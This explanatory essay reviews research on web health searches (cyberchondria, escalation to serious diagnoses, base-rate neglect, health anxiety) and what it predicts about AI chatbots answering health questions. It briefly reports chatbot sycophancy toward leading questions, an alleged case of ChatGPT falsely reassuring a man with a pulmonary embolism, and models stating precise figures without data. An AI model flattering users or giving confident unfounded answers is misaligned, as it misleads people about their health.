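# What research on web health searches predicts about AI chatbots and users' beliefs

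## How do people look up health questions, and how does a chatbot differ from a search engine?

People have long tried to answer health questions at home before seeing a clinician, or instead of seeing one. They once used family medical books. For about twenty-five years, the usual place to start online has been a search engine, where a person types in a symptom or the name of a drug and reads the results. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing number of people have put the same questions to a chatbot, a conversational AI system built on a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it). Researchers have long studied whether searching makes people anxious, whether it makes them better or worse at diagnosing themselves, whether it changes their minds about treatments, and how it affects their dealings with doctors. There is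 less evidence on chatbots, and it goes out of date quickly because companies replace their models every few months. The search studies can therefore help predict how chatbots affect people, provided the two tools are alike in the ways that produce these effects.

A search engine returns a ranked list of links to pages written for a general reader by many different authors, including hospitals, charities, newspapers, supplement sellers and patients on forums. The searcher chooses which pages to open, compares them and puts together an answer. A chatbot returns one composed answer, and the user can reply by asking what a word means, objecting or adding a detail. Some chatbots search the web first and attach links, but the chatbot then does the selecting and combining that the searcher used to do.

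The difference between search engines and chatbots has become less clear. Google and Bing now often place an AI-written summary above the links. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (2026), 77% of US adults said they saw these summaries at least sometimes. The share who said they saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59% in August 2026. People searching in a 2026 study may well have seen a paragraph of generated text with links underneath, instead of the list of links that people saw in a 2012 study.

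### Four concepts and a rash

*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) opens with the example of a rash on the arm that could be eczema or hand, foot and mouth disease, a viral infection mostly of small children. Self-diagnosis is deciding which it is without a clinician. Triage is deciding where and how soon to seek care, such as using a cream at home, booking an appointment for next week or going to the emergency department tonight. Someone who confuses the two conditions can still triage correctly, because neither usually needs urgent treatment. Health anxiety is worry about having or getting a serious illness, and it ranges from mild concern to a clinical disorder. Someone with health anxiety might keep fearing that the rash is something much worse, even after getting a reasonable answer.

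The base rate of a condition is how common it is in a population. Suppose, using invented numbers, that among adults with a new itchy patch, eczema is 100 times as common as the viral infection. One person's patch looks like the photographs of the infection, and the infection produces that look three times as often as eczema does. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds of infection, 1/100, by the strength of the evidence, 3, to give odds of 3/100. Eczema is still more than thirty times as likely. Someone who only compares photographs overlooks how much more common eczema is. When the rare condition is a cancer, the same mistake can lead a person from a common symptom to a frightening explanation within minutes, which researchers call escalation.

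False reassurance can do more damage than false alarm. Tanatarova reports that a Florida man sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment when he had a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs, and that he nearly died as a result. A definition of harm from looking up health questions therefore has to cover both errors, and a change to the tool that reduces one may increase the other.

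### How many people search, and how many ask a chatbot

*Health Online 2013* (Pew Research Center, 2013) is based on telephone interviews with 3,014 US adults in August and September 2012. Thirty-five percent had at some time gone online to work out what condition they or someone else might have, and 59% had looked online for health information of any sort in the past year (Pew Research Center, 2013, press release). Of that 59%, 77% started their most recent search at a search engine and 13% at a specialist site such as WebMD. Pew had asked a similar question in 2000, when fewer than half of American adults had internet access, and Susannah Fox of Pew told MobiHealthNews that the result was essentially the same.

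In that survey, as many people had last searched about someone else's health as about their own (39% each), so the person reading the page is often not the patient. People also used searches to decide whether to seek care. Of those who tried to diagnose a condition online, 46% concluded that it needed a professional's attention and 38% that they could deal with it at home.

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, give the fullest picture of chatbot use. They surveyed 3,488 US adults for Pew in June 2026 and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Speed was the most common reason, at 28%. A quarter of adults used chatbots to look for the cause of symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% somewhat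 helpful, but these ratings don't show whether it was accurate. Use was higher among younger, better-educated and better-off adults, as was also true of online diagnosis in 2012. A simple comparison of users with non-users would therefore partly reflect these differences.

More people look up health questions with a search engine than with AI. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found in a February and March poll that 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information or advice in the past year, while 32% had used AI. When YouGov asked in July 2026 where people had turned first over the previous three months, 24% named a search engine and 8% an AI tool. Still, OpenAI reports in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 300 million people bring health-related questions to ChatGPT each week.

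Polls give different figures for the share of people who use chatbots for health questions, apparently mostly because the polls worded their questions differently. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report 25% from a Gallup survey in late 2025. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* reports 22% from October 2025. KFF (2026) asked about monthly use in May 2026 and found 29%. Verasight found much higher figures in June 2025, when it asked about use in the past year and gave each half of its sample a different term. *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools* reports that 52% of one half had used an "artificial intelligence tool", and *Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions* reports that 49% of the other half had used a "large language model".

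| Poll | Who counts as a user | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2025 | Used an AI tool for health at least once in the past year | 52% |
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | Gets health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| Gallup (Raynes and Maese), October–December 2025 | Has used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | Used AI for physical or mental health in the past year | 32% |
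| KFF, May 2026 | Uses AI for health at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew (Kikuchi and colleagues), June 2026 | Ever uses a chatbot for at least one of eight reasons | 34% |

Verasight tested two names for the technology and got results within the margin of error, so the choice of name hardly mattered. The results depended much more on how much use was required to count. Verasight offered "once or twice" as an answer, so it counted people who had tried the tools only once. If we count only people who used them at least once or twice a month, the figures for its two half-samples fall to 31% and 29%, close to KFF's monthly figure. Pew's earlier question has the opposite effect, because "at least sometimes" excludes everyone who answers "rarely". Its later question listed eight specific uses, each of which could remind people of a time they had used the tools.

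The surveys also differ in what they count. KFF's 32% includes mental health; for physical health alone the figure is 29%. Of Gallup's recent users, 55% had used AI tools inside web searches, such as Google's summaries. Pew put its health questions only to the 51% who had just said they use a chatbot, according to the questionnaire in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Half of those said yes to the question about symptoms, which gives the 25% of all adults. Someone who reads AI summaries but never opens a chatbot could therefore count as a user in Gallup's survey but not in Pew's. The time window for Gallup's 25% is also unclear. Raynes and Maese give none for that figure, while the Associated Press story on PBS (2026) describes it as use in the past 30 days.

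The most reliable evidence of growth comes from KFF, which has repeated the same question. Its monthly figure rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, or about half a point a month. At that pace, real growth would explain about four of the twelve points between Pew's two results, and differences in question wording probably explain most of the rest.

### Five features that could change the effect on beliefs

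A search engine's list of links can show readers that sources disagree. If one page blames dry skin and the next an infection, the reader at least learns that the question is open. A chatbot's single answer removes that warning, and readers can't see what it leaves out, so there is reason to expect more harm from chatbots than from search. But many medical pages cover one disease each, and describe rare diseases as fully as common ones, so readers have to judge for themselves which is likelier. A chatbot can list the possible causes together, with the likeliest first. Chatbot users may not look for a second opinion, though. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online crowd workers. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health, only 12 cross-checked what they read. The chatbot users also followed chatbot advice less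 often than advice from search engines, so less checking did not necessarily mean more belief.

Both users and chatbots can ask follow-up questions, but the chatbot's questions are the more promising kind. A doctor knows to ask when a rash began and whether the patient has a fever, details a layperson may not think to mention. Participants in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) tried to recall what clinicians usually asked them and used it as a checklist for what to type. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a system at Google that asked users such questions itself. In a blinded study, 130 people discussed a health question of their own with this system and with the unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model Google has since superseded, in random order. They rated the version that asked questions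 as more helpful and better tailored to them. The study measured preference and did not establish that anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

Chatbots may do more harm than search engines because users can steer their answers. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found leading questions that can induce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. A leading query also affects search results, but a searcher cannot change what a web page says by arguing with it. How much this steering matters depends on whether people continue the conversation. Paruchuri and colleagues' collection averages a little over two user messages per conversation. In the chatbot logs from 956 patient visits analyzed in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), 81.5% of conversations ended after one message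 and one reply, which makes them much like a search that returns a single result.

**Memory of the user.** A web page gives the same information to a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old, although the base rates of most serious diseases differ enormously between them. A chatbot with access to the user's age, history and earlier test results could start from the right base rate. Since July 2026, OpenAI has let US users connect medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, which can also form memories from health conversations. But outdated information could affect later answers. OpenAI warns that a medication may remain listed after the user has stopped taking it, and a passing fear that the user once typed in could have a similar effect. In October 2025, before that launch, Pew Research Center found that 23% of those who got health information from chatbots called it highly personalized, compared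 with about one in ten or fewer for major health websites and 52% for health care providers.

**A confident and friendly tone.** A web page carries clues about its author, such as a hospital's name or an advertisement for the remedy it recommends. A chatbot can give wrong answers as fluently and politely as right ones, and a reader may mistake that tone for competence. Experiments can test whether people trust such answers more than a list of links. A gentle answer might also get an embarrassed person to a clinic sooner than a page of alarming photographs would. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 18% of adults used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about, and 21% in YouGov's poll said that not being judged was an advantage of AI.

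**Stated probabilities.** A list of links contains no estimate for the searcher's own case, even if some of the pages give figures for the population. A chatbot can offer one, and for the rash it could supply the factor of 100 that the photographs leave out. Of the five features, this one bears most directly on base-rate neglect. It also creates a new risk of error, because a model can produce a precise figure with no data behind it, or a correct figure for the wrong group. For example, serious disease is far more common among patients referred to a specialist than among people at home with the same symptom. Developers have so far advertised something vaguer than stated probabilities. In Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), OpenAI describes its GPT-5 models, which it has since replaced, as more likely to use hedging language. A hedge such as "This is probably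 nothing serious" doesn't tell the reader whether "probably" means 60% or 99.9%.

### What makes a prediction from search to chatbots sound

A finding about search engines applies to chatbots if its cause is also present when people use a chatbot, not merely because people ask both about health. Some causes lie in the person. Reassurance seeking, which means looking for confirmation that nothing is wrong, relieves worry briefly and can strengthen the urge to check again. This cycle doesn't depend on a list of links, so it should continue when people switch to a chatbot. It may even become stronger, because a chatbot will answer the same question repeatedly at any hour.

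It is harder to predict whether imbalances in web text will affect chatbots' answers. Language models learn partly from the same web pages that searchers read, so a surplus of writing about rare diseases could lead chatbots to overemphasize them. But developers then train the models further, and OpenAI reports training models specifically for health conversations. This training may remove the imbalance, or it may overcorrect and make the answers falsely reassuring. Only tests of current models can show which happens.

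Findings about web searches apply least well to chatbots when they depend on how the results are displayed. If searchers believed a claim because it was at the top of the results page, that effect can't recur with a chatbot, which has no results page. The first cause a chatbot lists for a symptom might influence users as much as the first link does, but that is a new hypothesis that needs its own experiment.

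An explanation of why search alarmed people should also predict what happens when the supposed cause is removed. If search alarmed people because it obscured base rates, a chatbot that states correct base rates should alarm them less than the same chatbot without those numbers. If both versions alarm people equally, the explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete, even if chatbots alarm people just as search did.

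## How did web search lead from common symptoms to serious diseases?

A search about a headache leads to brain tumors only if the search engine shows pages that mention tumors and the searcher then looks into them. *Cyberchondria* (2009), by Ryen White and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, measured both steps. The title is a word the press had coined, which they used to mean an unfounded escalation of concern about common symptoms after reading search results and web pages. They counted which causes web pages named for three symptoms, then tracked what thousands of people typed after searching for a symptom.

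### Counting the causes that web pages name

White and Horvitz compared three sets of pages. The first was a random sample of 40 million web pages, gathered by following links from a directory maintained by human editors. They collected the other two by searching for a symptom's name alone on Live Search, Microsoft's general search engine at the time, and on MSN Health and Fitness, a medical site with articles from sources such as the Mayo Clinic. They counted how often each symptom appeared with each of three causes, leaving out cases with a negation such as "not" within five words of the symptom.

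| Symptom | Cause | Web crawl | Search results | Medical site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | Caffeine withdrawal | .29 | .26 | .25 |
| Headache | Tension | .68 | .48 | .75 |
| Headache | Brain tumor | .03 | .26 | .00 |
| Muscle twitches | Benign fasciculation (harmless twitching) | .53 | .12 | .34 |
| Muscle twitches | Muscle strain | .40 | .38 | .66 |
| Muscle twitches | ALS | .07 | .50 | .00 |
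| Chest pain | Indigestion | .28 | .35 | .38 |
| Chest pain | Heartburn | .57 | .28 | .52 |
| Chest pain | Heart attack | .15 | .37 | .10 |

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles. It made up half of the count for muscle twitches in the search results, although such twitches are usually harmless.

The three figures for each symptom add up to 1 in every column, so the .26 seems to be the brain tumor's share of the mentions of these three causes, not the share of pages that mention a tumor. Colds, migraine and eyestrain are missing, and including them would have lowered all three figures. The middle column probably covers the top 100 results. White and Horvitz give the top ten in one version of the paper, but the top 100 in another version and in a later description of the study.

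White and Horvitz's table suggests that the search engine contributed more to the problem than the amount of writing about rare diseases, which they give much of the blame. Brain tumors had a share of .03 in the web at large and .26 in the search results, so selecting and ranking pages raised their share more than eightfold. For ALS the increase was sevenfold. Three symptoms and one search engine are a narrow basis for a general rule, but the pattern is the same for all three symptoms.

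### Why .26 is not the chance of a tumor

A page count depends on what people write about and what a search engine shows, so it doesn't measure how common a disease is. People write more about brain tumors than their frequency would justify because the disease is deadly and complicated.

White and Horvitz set the .26 against the annual incidence of brain tumors in the United States, .000116, or about one new case a year for every 8,600 people. The page count is some 2,200 times as large. But it would be wrong to conclude that search exaggerated the danger 2,200-fold, because the incidence covers everyone, with or without a headache. The searcher wants to know the chance of a tumor given a headache, and Bayes' rule gives it as:

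P(tumor | headache) = P(headache | tumor) × P(tumor) ÷ P(headache)

The incidence gives only P(tumor), but that is enough to set an upper limit on P(tumor | headache), because P(headache | tumor) cannot be more than 1. Suppose, as an invented figure, that half of all people have a headache at some point in a year. Even if every new tumor caused headaches, the chance that someone with a headache had a new tumor would be at most .000116 ÷ .5, or about 1 in 4,300. For the .26 to be right, no more than about one person in 2,200 could have had a headache that year. Headaches are far more common than that, so the page-count estimate is too high whatever share of tumors cause headaches.

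The ceiling applies to the average person with a headache. Someone who searches online may have an unusual headache, such as one that is new or getting steadily worse. Those details can change the odds, but the query "headache" doesn't include them. White and Horvitz point out that clinicians combine such details with the patient's age and sex, while searchers tend to start from a single symptom described in general terms.

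Age matters a great deal for chest pain. White and Horvitz cite annual rates of a first major cardiovascular event of .003 for men aged 35 to 44 and .074 for men aged 85 to 94, a 25-fold difference. The medical site gave heart attacks a much smaller share than the search engine did (.10 against .37), which would suit younger men better than older ones. A low share is not always better, since a page that never mentioned brain tumors would not help the rare reader who has one, even though .00 is closer to the true chance than .26.

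Two biases can lead readers from a skewed set of pages to a false belief. Base-rate neglect is the mistake of ignoring how common each condition is, as when someone judges a rash by photographs alone. Availability bias is the tendency to judge something likelier because examples of it come easily to mind, as they do after reading three pages about tumors. White and Horvitz took both biases from earlier psychology experiments and proposed them as explanations, but did not test either in their searchers.

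### What 8,732 people typed next

For the second part of the study, White and Horvitz used 11 months of records from a browser toolbar whose users had agreed to share their activity. The records covered searches on Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine. The researchers picked out 8,732 people who had searched for at least one of 12 symptoms, such as headache, rash, fatigue or chest pain. These people had 11,158 search sessions that included a symptom. A session ended after 30 minutes without activity.

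A program then sorted the sessions by what users searched for after the symptom. If someone typed "headache" and later "brain tumor treatment", the program counted an escalation. If the later query was "caffeine withdrawal symptoms", it counted a move to a benign explanation. It found escalation in 5.3% of sessions, a move to a benign explanation in 7.4% and no change in 87.3%. In 91.6% of the escalations, the later query named a serious illness. The rest added a word that signaled severity, as when "chest pain" became "severe chest pain".

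The program could recognize only the illnesses on its list for each symptom, and only if they came after the symptom. A person who went from "rash" to "meningitis" counted as no change, because meningitis was not on the list for rash. White and Horvitz therefore read through 250 of the no-change sessions and found a serious illness in 31.4% of them. Applying that share to all the no-change sessions and adding the original 5.3% gives their revised estimate, 32.7%. (They put moves to benign explanations at 25.3%, but the same calculation gives about 23%.)

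The estimate of about a third is probably too high if escalation means moving from a symptom to a serious illness. The serious illness came before the symptom in 8% of the no-change sessions, and both were in the same query in another 6%. Someone who types "brain tumor" and then "headache" already had the illness in mind. If only the 17% with an unlisted illness count, the estimate falls to about 20% of sessions. With just 250 sessions read by hand, chance alone could also move either estimate by several percentage points.

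Sessions with an escalation averaged 25 queries and 29 pages, compared with 17 queries and 16 pages when people moved to a benign explanation. A larger share of the medical pages in escalation sessions came from sites that White and Horvitz classed as trusted (25% against 19%), so dubious websites cannot be the whole explanation. But "trusted" meant only that the address ended in .edu, .gov or .org, and almost anyone can register a .org address. These figures also cover the whole session, and a frightened person may well read more hospital pages after the escalation, so the reading could be a result of the fear rather than its cause.

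On average, people went from looking up a symptom to looking up a serious illness in 133 seconds, after viewing 2.2 pages, compared with 92 seconds and 1.1 pages for a benign explanation. White and Horvitz suggest that each extra page has some chance of mentioning something alarming, so the risk grows as people read more.

Some people may be more prone to escalate than others. Of the 700 people who escalated or moved to a benign explanation at least once, 230 escalated, 491 moved to a benign explanation, and only 21 did both. They averaged two such sessions each, so many more would have done both if everyone had been equally likely to escalate in each session. A stable temperament would explain this, but so would a persistent symptom, since someone whose chest pain comes from heart disease will keep searching for heart disease. Among people who escalated, five measures of their medical searching,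 such as how many medical pages they viewed per day, accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how often they did so.

White and Horvitz also looked for health concerns that lasted beyond a single session. They found that 13.5% of the 8,732 people later returned to a symptom or condition they had searched for, but fewer than a quarter of these returns were to a serious illness. Searches for the same serious illness were 19 days apart on average, compared with 11 days for common explanations. For 5.5% of people, an earlier health concern interrupted a later session that had begun with something else. "Cancer" made up 65% of the returns to serious illnesses. A family coping with a real diagnosis would leave the same search records as a person with a groundless fear.

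### What searchers said about themselves

Because queries don't record feelings, White and Horvitz also sent a survey to 5,000 Microsoft employees. The 515 who completed it were mostly men, with an average age of 36, and all had searched for health information. One in five said that searches for basic symptoms always or often led them to read about serious illnesses. Only 3.5% considered themselves hypochondriacs.

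The survey gives the most direct evidence that people mistook search results for a diagnosis. Although no search engine ranked pages by how likely each illness was, 23.5% of respondents said they always or often took the order of the results that way, and only 22.3% said they never did. But of the 198 people who traced their anxiety to a source, 11% blamed the ranking and 71% blamed the pages they had opened from the results. When asked what about the content made them anxious, 64% chose the mention of serious explanations and 36% chose the lack of harmless ones.

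White and Horvitz's *Experiences with Web Search on Medical Concerns and Self Diagnosis* reports that searching had at some time made 38.5% of the survey's respondents more anxious about a suspected condition and 50.3% less anxious. When asked what eased their worries, 90% named authoritative sources, which were also more common in escalating sessions. Web content had prompted 122 people to make an appointment they would not otherwise have made, and 73% of them said the visit showed that their worries were unjustified. The search may have been useful for the other 27%. The respondents worked for a technology company and only one in ten of those invited took part, so these percentages are weak evidence about the general public.

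### What the logs cannot show

The search logs recorded what people typed, but not how they felt. A person who searches for "brain tumor" after "headache" may be terrified, mildly curious or writing an essay. White and Horvitz acknowledge this, and for the log study they widened "cyberchondria" to include increased attention to serious illness, with or without anxiety. The logs also left out events away from the computer, such as a conversation with a doctor or a relative's diagnosis. The abstract of one version of the paper describes escalation as "influenced by" the medical content that people viewed, while the other version uses "associated with". The logs support only the second wording, since the study did not assign people to read particular pages. Other kinds of study are needed to find out whether searching makes people anxious or anxious people search more.

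Their later work makes outside causes look more important. In *Studies of the Onset & Persistence of Medical Concerns in Search Logs*, White and Horvitz (2012) followed about 170,000 people for three months and found that 60% of medical sessions began with the name of a condition, so in most sessions the searcher already had an illness in mind. In *From Health Search to Health Care* (White and Horvitz, 2013), they aligned the records of 9,740 people by the day each first searched for a doctor, clinic or other source of care. Searches for serious illnesses rose a few weeks after that day, possibly because some people had been diagnosed by then.

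In the three-month study, people whose first search for a condition was for a benign one had made more medical queries beforehand (7.7 on average) than those who began with a serious illness (5.3). White and Horvitz suggest that longer reading may have left the first group better informed. This pattern over weeks also fits poorly with the idea that every extra page adds to the risk, although more reading within an hour did go with escalation. The study found interruptions in 30.3% of users, far above the earlier 5.5%, but it counted a return to any condition, including benign ones, and did not require an escalation first.

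### Predicting the next query

If pages contribute to escalation, their content should help predict it. White and Horvitz (2010) tested this in *Predicting Escalations of Medical Queries Based on Web Page Structure and Content*, using 6,000 pages that people had viewed after searching for one of six symptoms. Among pages that mentioned both serious and benign explanations, escalation followed 68.6% of the time when the serious illness came first and 33.4% when the benign one did. They suggest that many people don't read to the end. Their best model, which used more than 40 features of each page, correctly predicted whether escalation would follow in 73.4% of cases.

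These percentages overstate the risk in ordinary searching, where escalation is much rarer, because White and Horvitz built a sample in which half the pages came before an escalation. If escalation followed 5% of pages, the same evidence would imply a risk of about 10% after a page that put the serious illness first and 3% after a page that put it last. The order would still matter a lot, but most readers of either page would not escalate.

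Three years later, in *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search* (2013), White and Horvitz treated the figure of roughly 70% as the rate at which real users escalate after such pages. They multiplied it by the share of alarming search results that led to such pages (44%) and concluded that more than 30% of clicks on those results would lead to escalation. That calculation ignores how rare escalation is outside the balanced sample, which White and Horvitz seem to have overlooked even though they had warned searchers about the same error.

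The 2013 paper also offers a plausible reason why the search engine over-represented serious illness. White and Horvitz examined the captions on Bing's results pages (the title, short extract and address shown for each result). They tracked mouse pointers and balanced the sample so that every position on the page counted equally. After resting the pointer on a caption, users clicked 28.5% of the time if it mentioned only serious illness and 9.4% of the time if it mentioned only benign explanations. Differences in human judges' relevance ratings did not explain the pattern of clicks.

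Search engines use clicks to rank results, so alarming results could rank higher because worried people click on them, and then reach more people. Captions that mentioned serious illnesses did cluster near the top of the results, but the full text of the pages showed no such pattern. White and Horvitz had no access to the weights Bing used for ranking, so this feedback loop remains an inference.

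Philipp and White (2014), in *Interactions between Health Searchers and Search Engines*, looked for a similar loop in the records of 190,000 people who had searched for headaches. Those with signs of earlier medical concern received more alarming results and also picked the more alarming pages among them. But alarming content on the results page did not seem to sway people as much as earlier work had suggested. Viewing alarming pages may even have briefly reduced their searches for real-world care, so people who move toward a frightening explanation do not necessarily go on to see a doctor.

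Page content also poorly predicted who would look for care. In *Web to World*, White and Horvitz studied searches for chest pain, muscle twitches and abdominal pain, and found that in just over 4% of sessions, people went on to search for a local doctor, clinic or hospital. In a balanced sample, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the last page viewed predicted such a search with 59.3% accuracy. Adding the person's behavior in that session and their search history raised accuracy to 77.7%, so these seem to have mattered at least as much as the page they had just read.

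### Do chatbots repeat the base-rate error?

White and Horvitz wanted search engines to detect when someone was attempting a self-diagnosis, and then to show how common each possible illness is, if possible for the person's age group. In *SIGIR Paper Aims to Understand Use of the Web for Diagnosis*, a Microsoft post about their work, Knies (2012) mentions the related idea of predicting an escalation and offering common, benign explanations first. A chatbot can do both in two sentences, but it won't necessarily do so.

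The search findings lead to different predictions for chatbots that search the web and those that don't. A chatbot that answers from its training draws on web text at large, which resembles the crawl more than the results page. Brain tumors had a share of .03 in the crawl, which is still far too high as a probability but much lower than the .26 in search results. A chatbot that searches the web and summarizes the top results could reintroduce the distortion from ranking. Training on users' ratings might also favor alarming answers, as clicks may have favored alarming pages on Bing, unless people prefer comforting answers.

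The search logs predate today's chatbots, so they cannot settle which prediction is right, but the page count is easy to adapt to them. A researcher could enter the single word "headache" in a few hundred new conversations with a current model and record which causes it names, in what order and with what likelihoods. Running the test with web search on and then off would show how much distortion comes from the ranked pages. The first answer deserves the most attention because about four in five conversations in the chatbot logs described earlier ended there.

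Scoring the answers is harder than collecting them. Naming a brain tumor is not in itself an error, and a count of mentions would not distinguish "this could be a brain tumor" from "fewer than 1 in 1,000 people with a headache like this have a tumor." The answers should be compared with the final diagnoses of people who had the same complaint in a similar setting, not with the incidence in the whole population. The test also needs cases in which the serious cause is a real possibility. A model that gave a man of 40 and a man of 90 the same calm answer about chest pain would do well on a count of alarming words, even though the base rate differs 25-fold between them.

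## Does looking up symptoms make people anxious, or do anxious people look them up?

Search logs can't answer this question, so psychologists have mostly used questionnaires that ask people how much they worry about their health and how they search. They have found that more anxious people search more. Searching could be making these people anxious, anxiety could be making them search, or something else, such as a new chest pain, could be causing both.

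### How psychologists measure cyberchondria

Early studies relied on one or two questions, such as how often people searched and how they felt afterward. In 2014, McElroy and Shevlin published the Cyberchondria Severity Scale, a questionnaire with 33 items, grouped into five subscales, about how often people do or feel certain things when they look up health information. Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, pooled earlier studies to estimate how closely each subscale relates to health anxiety. In the table, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

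| Subscale | What it covers | Correlation with health anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Worry, panic or irritation because of searching | .66 |
| Excessiveness | Repeated searches on one topic, using many sources | .59 |
| Compulsion | Searches that interrupt other activities | .46 |
| Reassurance | Wanting a doctor's reassurance after reading something online | .44 |
| Mistrust | Doubt about whether to trust a doctor over one's own findings | .24 |

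Mistrust is only weakly related to the other subscales, and many researchers now leave it out. Without it, the scale correlates at .63 with health anxiety.

The correlation between the distress subscale and health anxiety is the strongest in the table but the least informative. People who worry about their health will report that health searches worry them, so the correlation is partly between anxiety and itself. The most common definition of cyberchondria, which Starcevic and Berle proposed in 2013, has a similar problem. It covers only searching that people do because they are anxious and that makes them more anxious. Someone who searches just as often but feels calmer afterward doesn't have cyberchondria by this definition, so studying people who do have it can't show whether searching usually raises anxiety.

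Circularity can't explain the whole relationship, though. The excessiveness subscale measures behavior, and it correlates with health anxiety nearly as strongly as the distress subscale does. Fergus and Russell also tested whether cyberchondria, health anxiety and obsessive-compulsive symptoms were the same thing. Their 375 participants' answers fit a model with three related but separate traits better than one that merged them.

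### What correlations of .34 and .62 mean

*The relationships between health anxiety, online health information seeking, and cyberchondria* (McMullan, Berle and colleagues, 2018) combined 20 studies with 7,373 participants. Ten measured searching itself, mostly by asking how often or how long people searched. Their average correlation with health anxiety was .34. The other ten used the Cyberchondria Severity Scale, and their average correlation was .62.

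If health anxiety and searching were unrelated, 50% of the more health-anxious half of the population would also be in the half that searches more. With a correlation of .34, the share is about 61%, assuming that scores on both measures follow a bell curve. On the same assumption, a correlation of .62 would put about 71% of the more anxious half in the upper half for cyberchondria. Health anxiety is therefore a fairly weak predictor of how much a particular person searches. It predicts their cyberchondria score better, but some of that extra accuracy comes from the distress items.

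The figure of .34 is also an average of correlations that ranged from .07 to .55 across studies. McMullan and colleagues could not explain this variation by participants' age or study quality.

Neither correlation shows what causes what, and 18 of the 20 studies measured anxiety and searching at a single point in time. Feeling ill may lead some people to both search more and worry more, and there is some evidence for this shared cause. Schenkel and colleagues describe a survey of 992 adults in which people who had looked up health information in the past three months were more health-anxious than those who had not. But when the survey's researchers took several psychological traits and physical symptoms into account together, only symptom severity still predicted who had searched.

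People differ when asked how searching affects them. In a survey by Fergus and Dolan, 31.4% said searching made them more anxious about their health and 40.7% said it made them less anxious. Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues found that 71.2% of people with low health anxiety felt the same or better during and after a search, compared with 32.8% of those with high health anxiety. Both results rely on people's memories of past searches, and anxious people may remember the frightening ones best.

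### Following the same people over time

Panel studies survey the same people repeatedly, so they can show whether a change in searching comes before a change in anxiety. In *The curious case of cyberchondria* (2016), te Poel and colleagues surveyed 5,322 Dutch respondents aged 16 to 93 four times, two months apart. They compared each person's searching and anxiety with that person's usual levels, to see whether people who searched more than usual in one round were more anxious than usual in the next. This method accounts for lasting differences between people, such as a tendency to worry, but not for temporary causes, such as a symptom that prompts a search and then gets worse.

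Among the 4,564 people below the clinical cutoff for health anxiety, increases in searching predicted later increases in anxiety, and increases in anxiety predicted later increases in searching. Among the 751 people above the cutoff, neither predicted the other. This is surprising because cyberchondria is supposed to affect these people most. Their anxiety may already have been so high that it had little room to rise. The group was also much smaller, so the study was less likely to detect an effect of the same size.

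Svestkova, Smahel and Dedkova (2025), in *Relationship Between Adolescent Health Anxiety and Health-Related Internet Use*, found a similar pattern in younger people. They surveyed 2,500 Czech adolescents aged 11 to 16 in June 2021, and 1,102 of them completed two more rounds at six-month intervals. The researchers divided the adolescents into three groups by their health anxiety in the first round:

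- **High anxiety:** Neither internet use nor anxiety predicted later changes in the other.
- **Medium anxiety:** More internet use predicted more anxiety six months later in both intervals (.16 and .18). More anxiety predicted more internet use only in the second interval (.15).
- **Low anxiety:** More internet use predicted more anxiety in the first interval (.17), and more anxiety predicted more internet use in the second (.11).

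Group size is a less convincing explanation here, because the high-anxiety group was larger than the medium one. But Svestkova and colleagues did not test whether the groups differed from one another, and the results are uneven, with five of twelve significant and three of those at p = .03. Effects above .12 count as large by the conventions for this kind of model, but they are modest in everyday terms. An adolescent whose internet use was one standard deviation above their usual level was later about a sixth of a standard deviation more anxious than usual.

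The adolescents also reported a broader range of activity than symptom searching, including reading, watching, liking, sharing and commenting on any health content, even posts about COVID-19. One of the four anxiety items was "Reading articles about disease makes me worry about my health." An adolescent who began reading more such articles might agree more strongly with that statement without becoming more anxious in any other way.

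A panel study in China with shorter gaps between surveys suggests that worry comes first. In *Exploring developmental trajectory of cyberchondria over time*, Zheng, Kim and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,271 people in June 2021, 816 of them in July and 654 in August. Health anxiety in June predicted feeling under-informed in July. People who felt under-informed in June searched more in July, and searching in July predicted cyberchondria in August. These results support both directions, with anxiety leading people to search by making them feel under-informed. The evidence is weakest for the link from searching to cyberchondria, because cyberchondria includes excessive searching, so the July searches partly predicted more searching. The study also used an older type of model that does not separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people.

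### What happens when researchers control what people read

Experiments can rule out the possibility that anxious people simply choose different pages. In a study that Schenkel and colleagues review, Norr and colleagues gave 52 students either medical pages with catastrophic explanations of bodily symptoms or general wellness pages. Those who read the medical pages scored higher on anxiety sensitivity, the tendency to see signs of anxiety, such as a racing heart, as dangerous. The effect appeared only in students who found uncertainty hard to tolerate.

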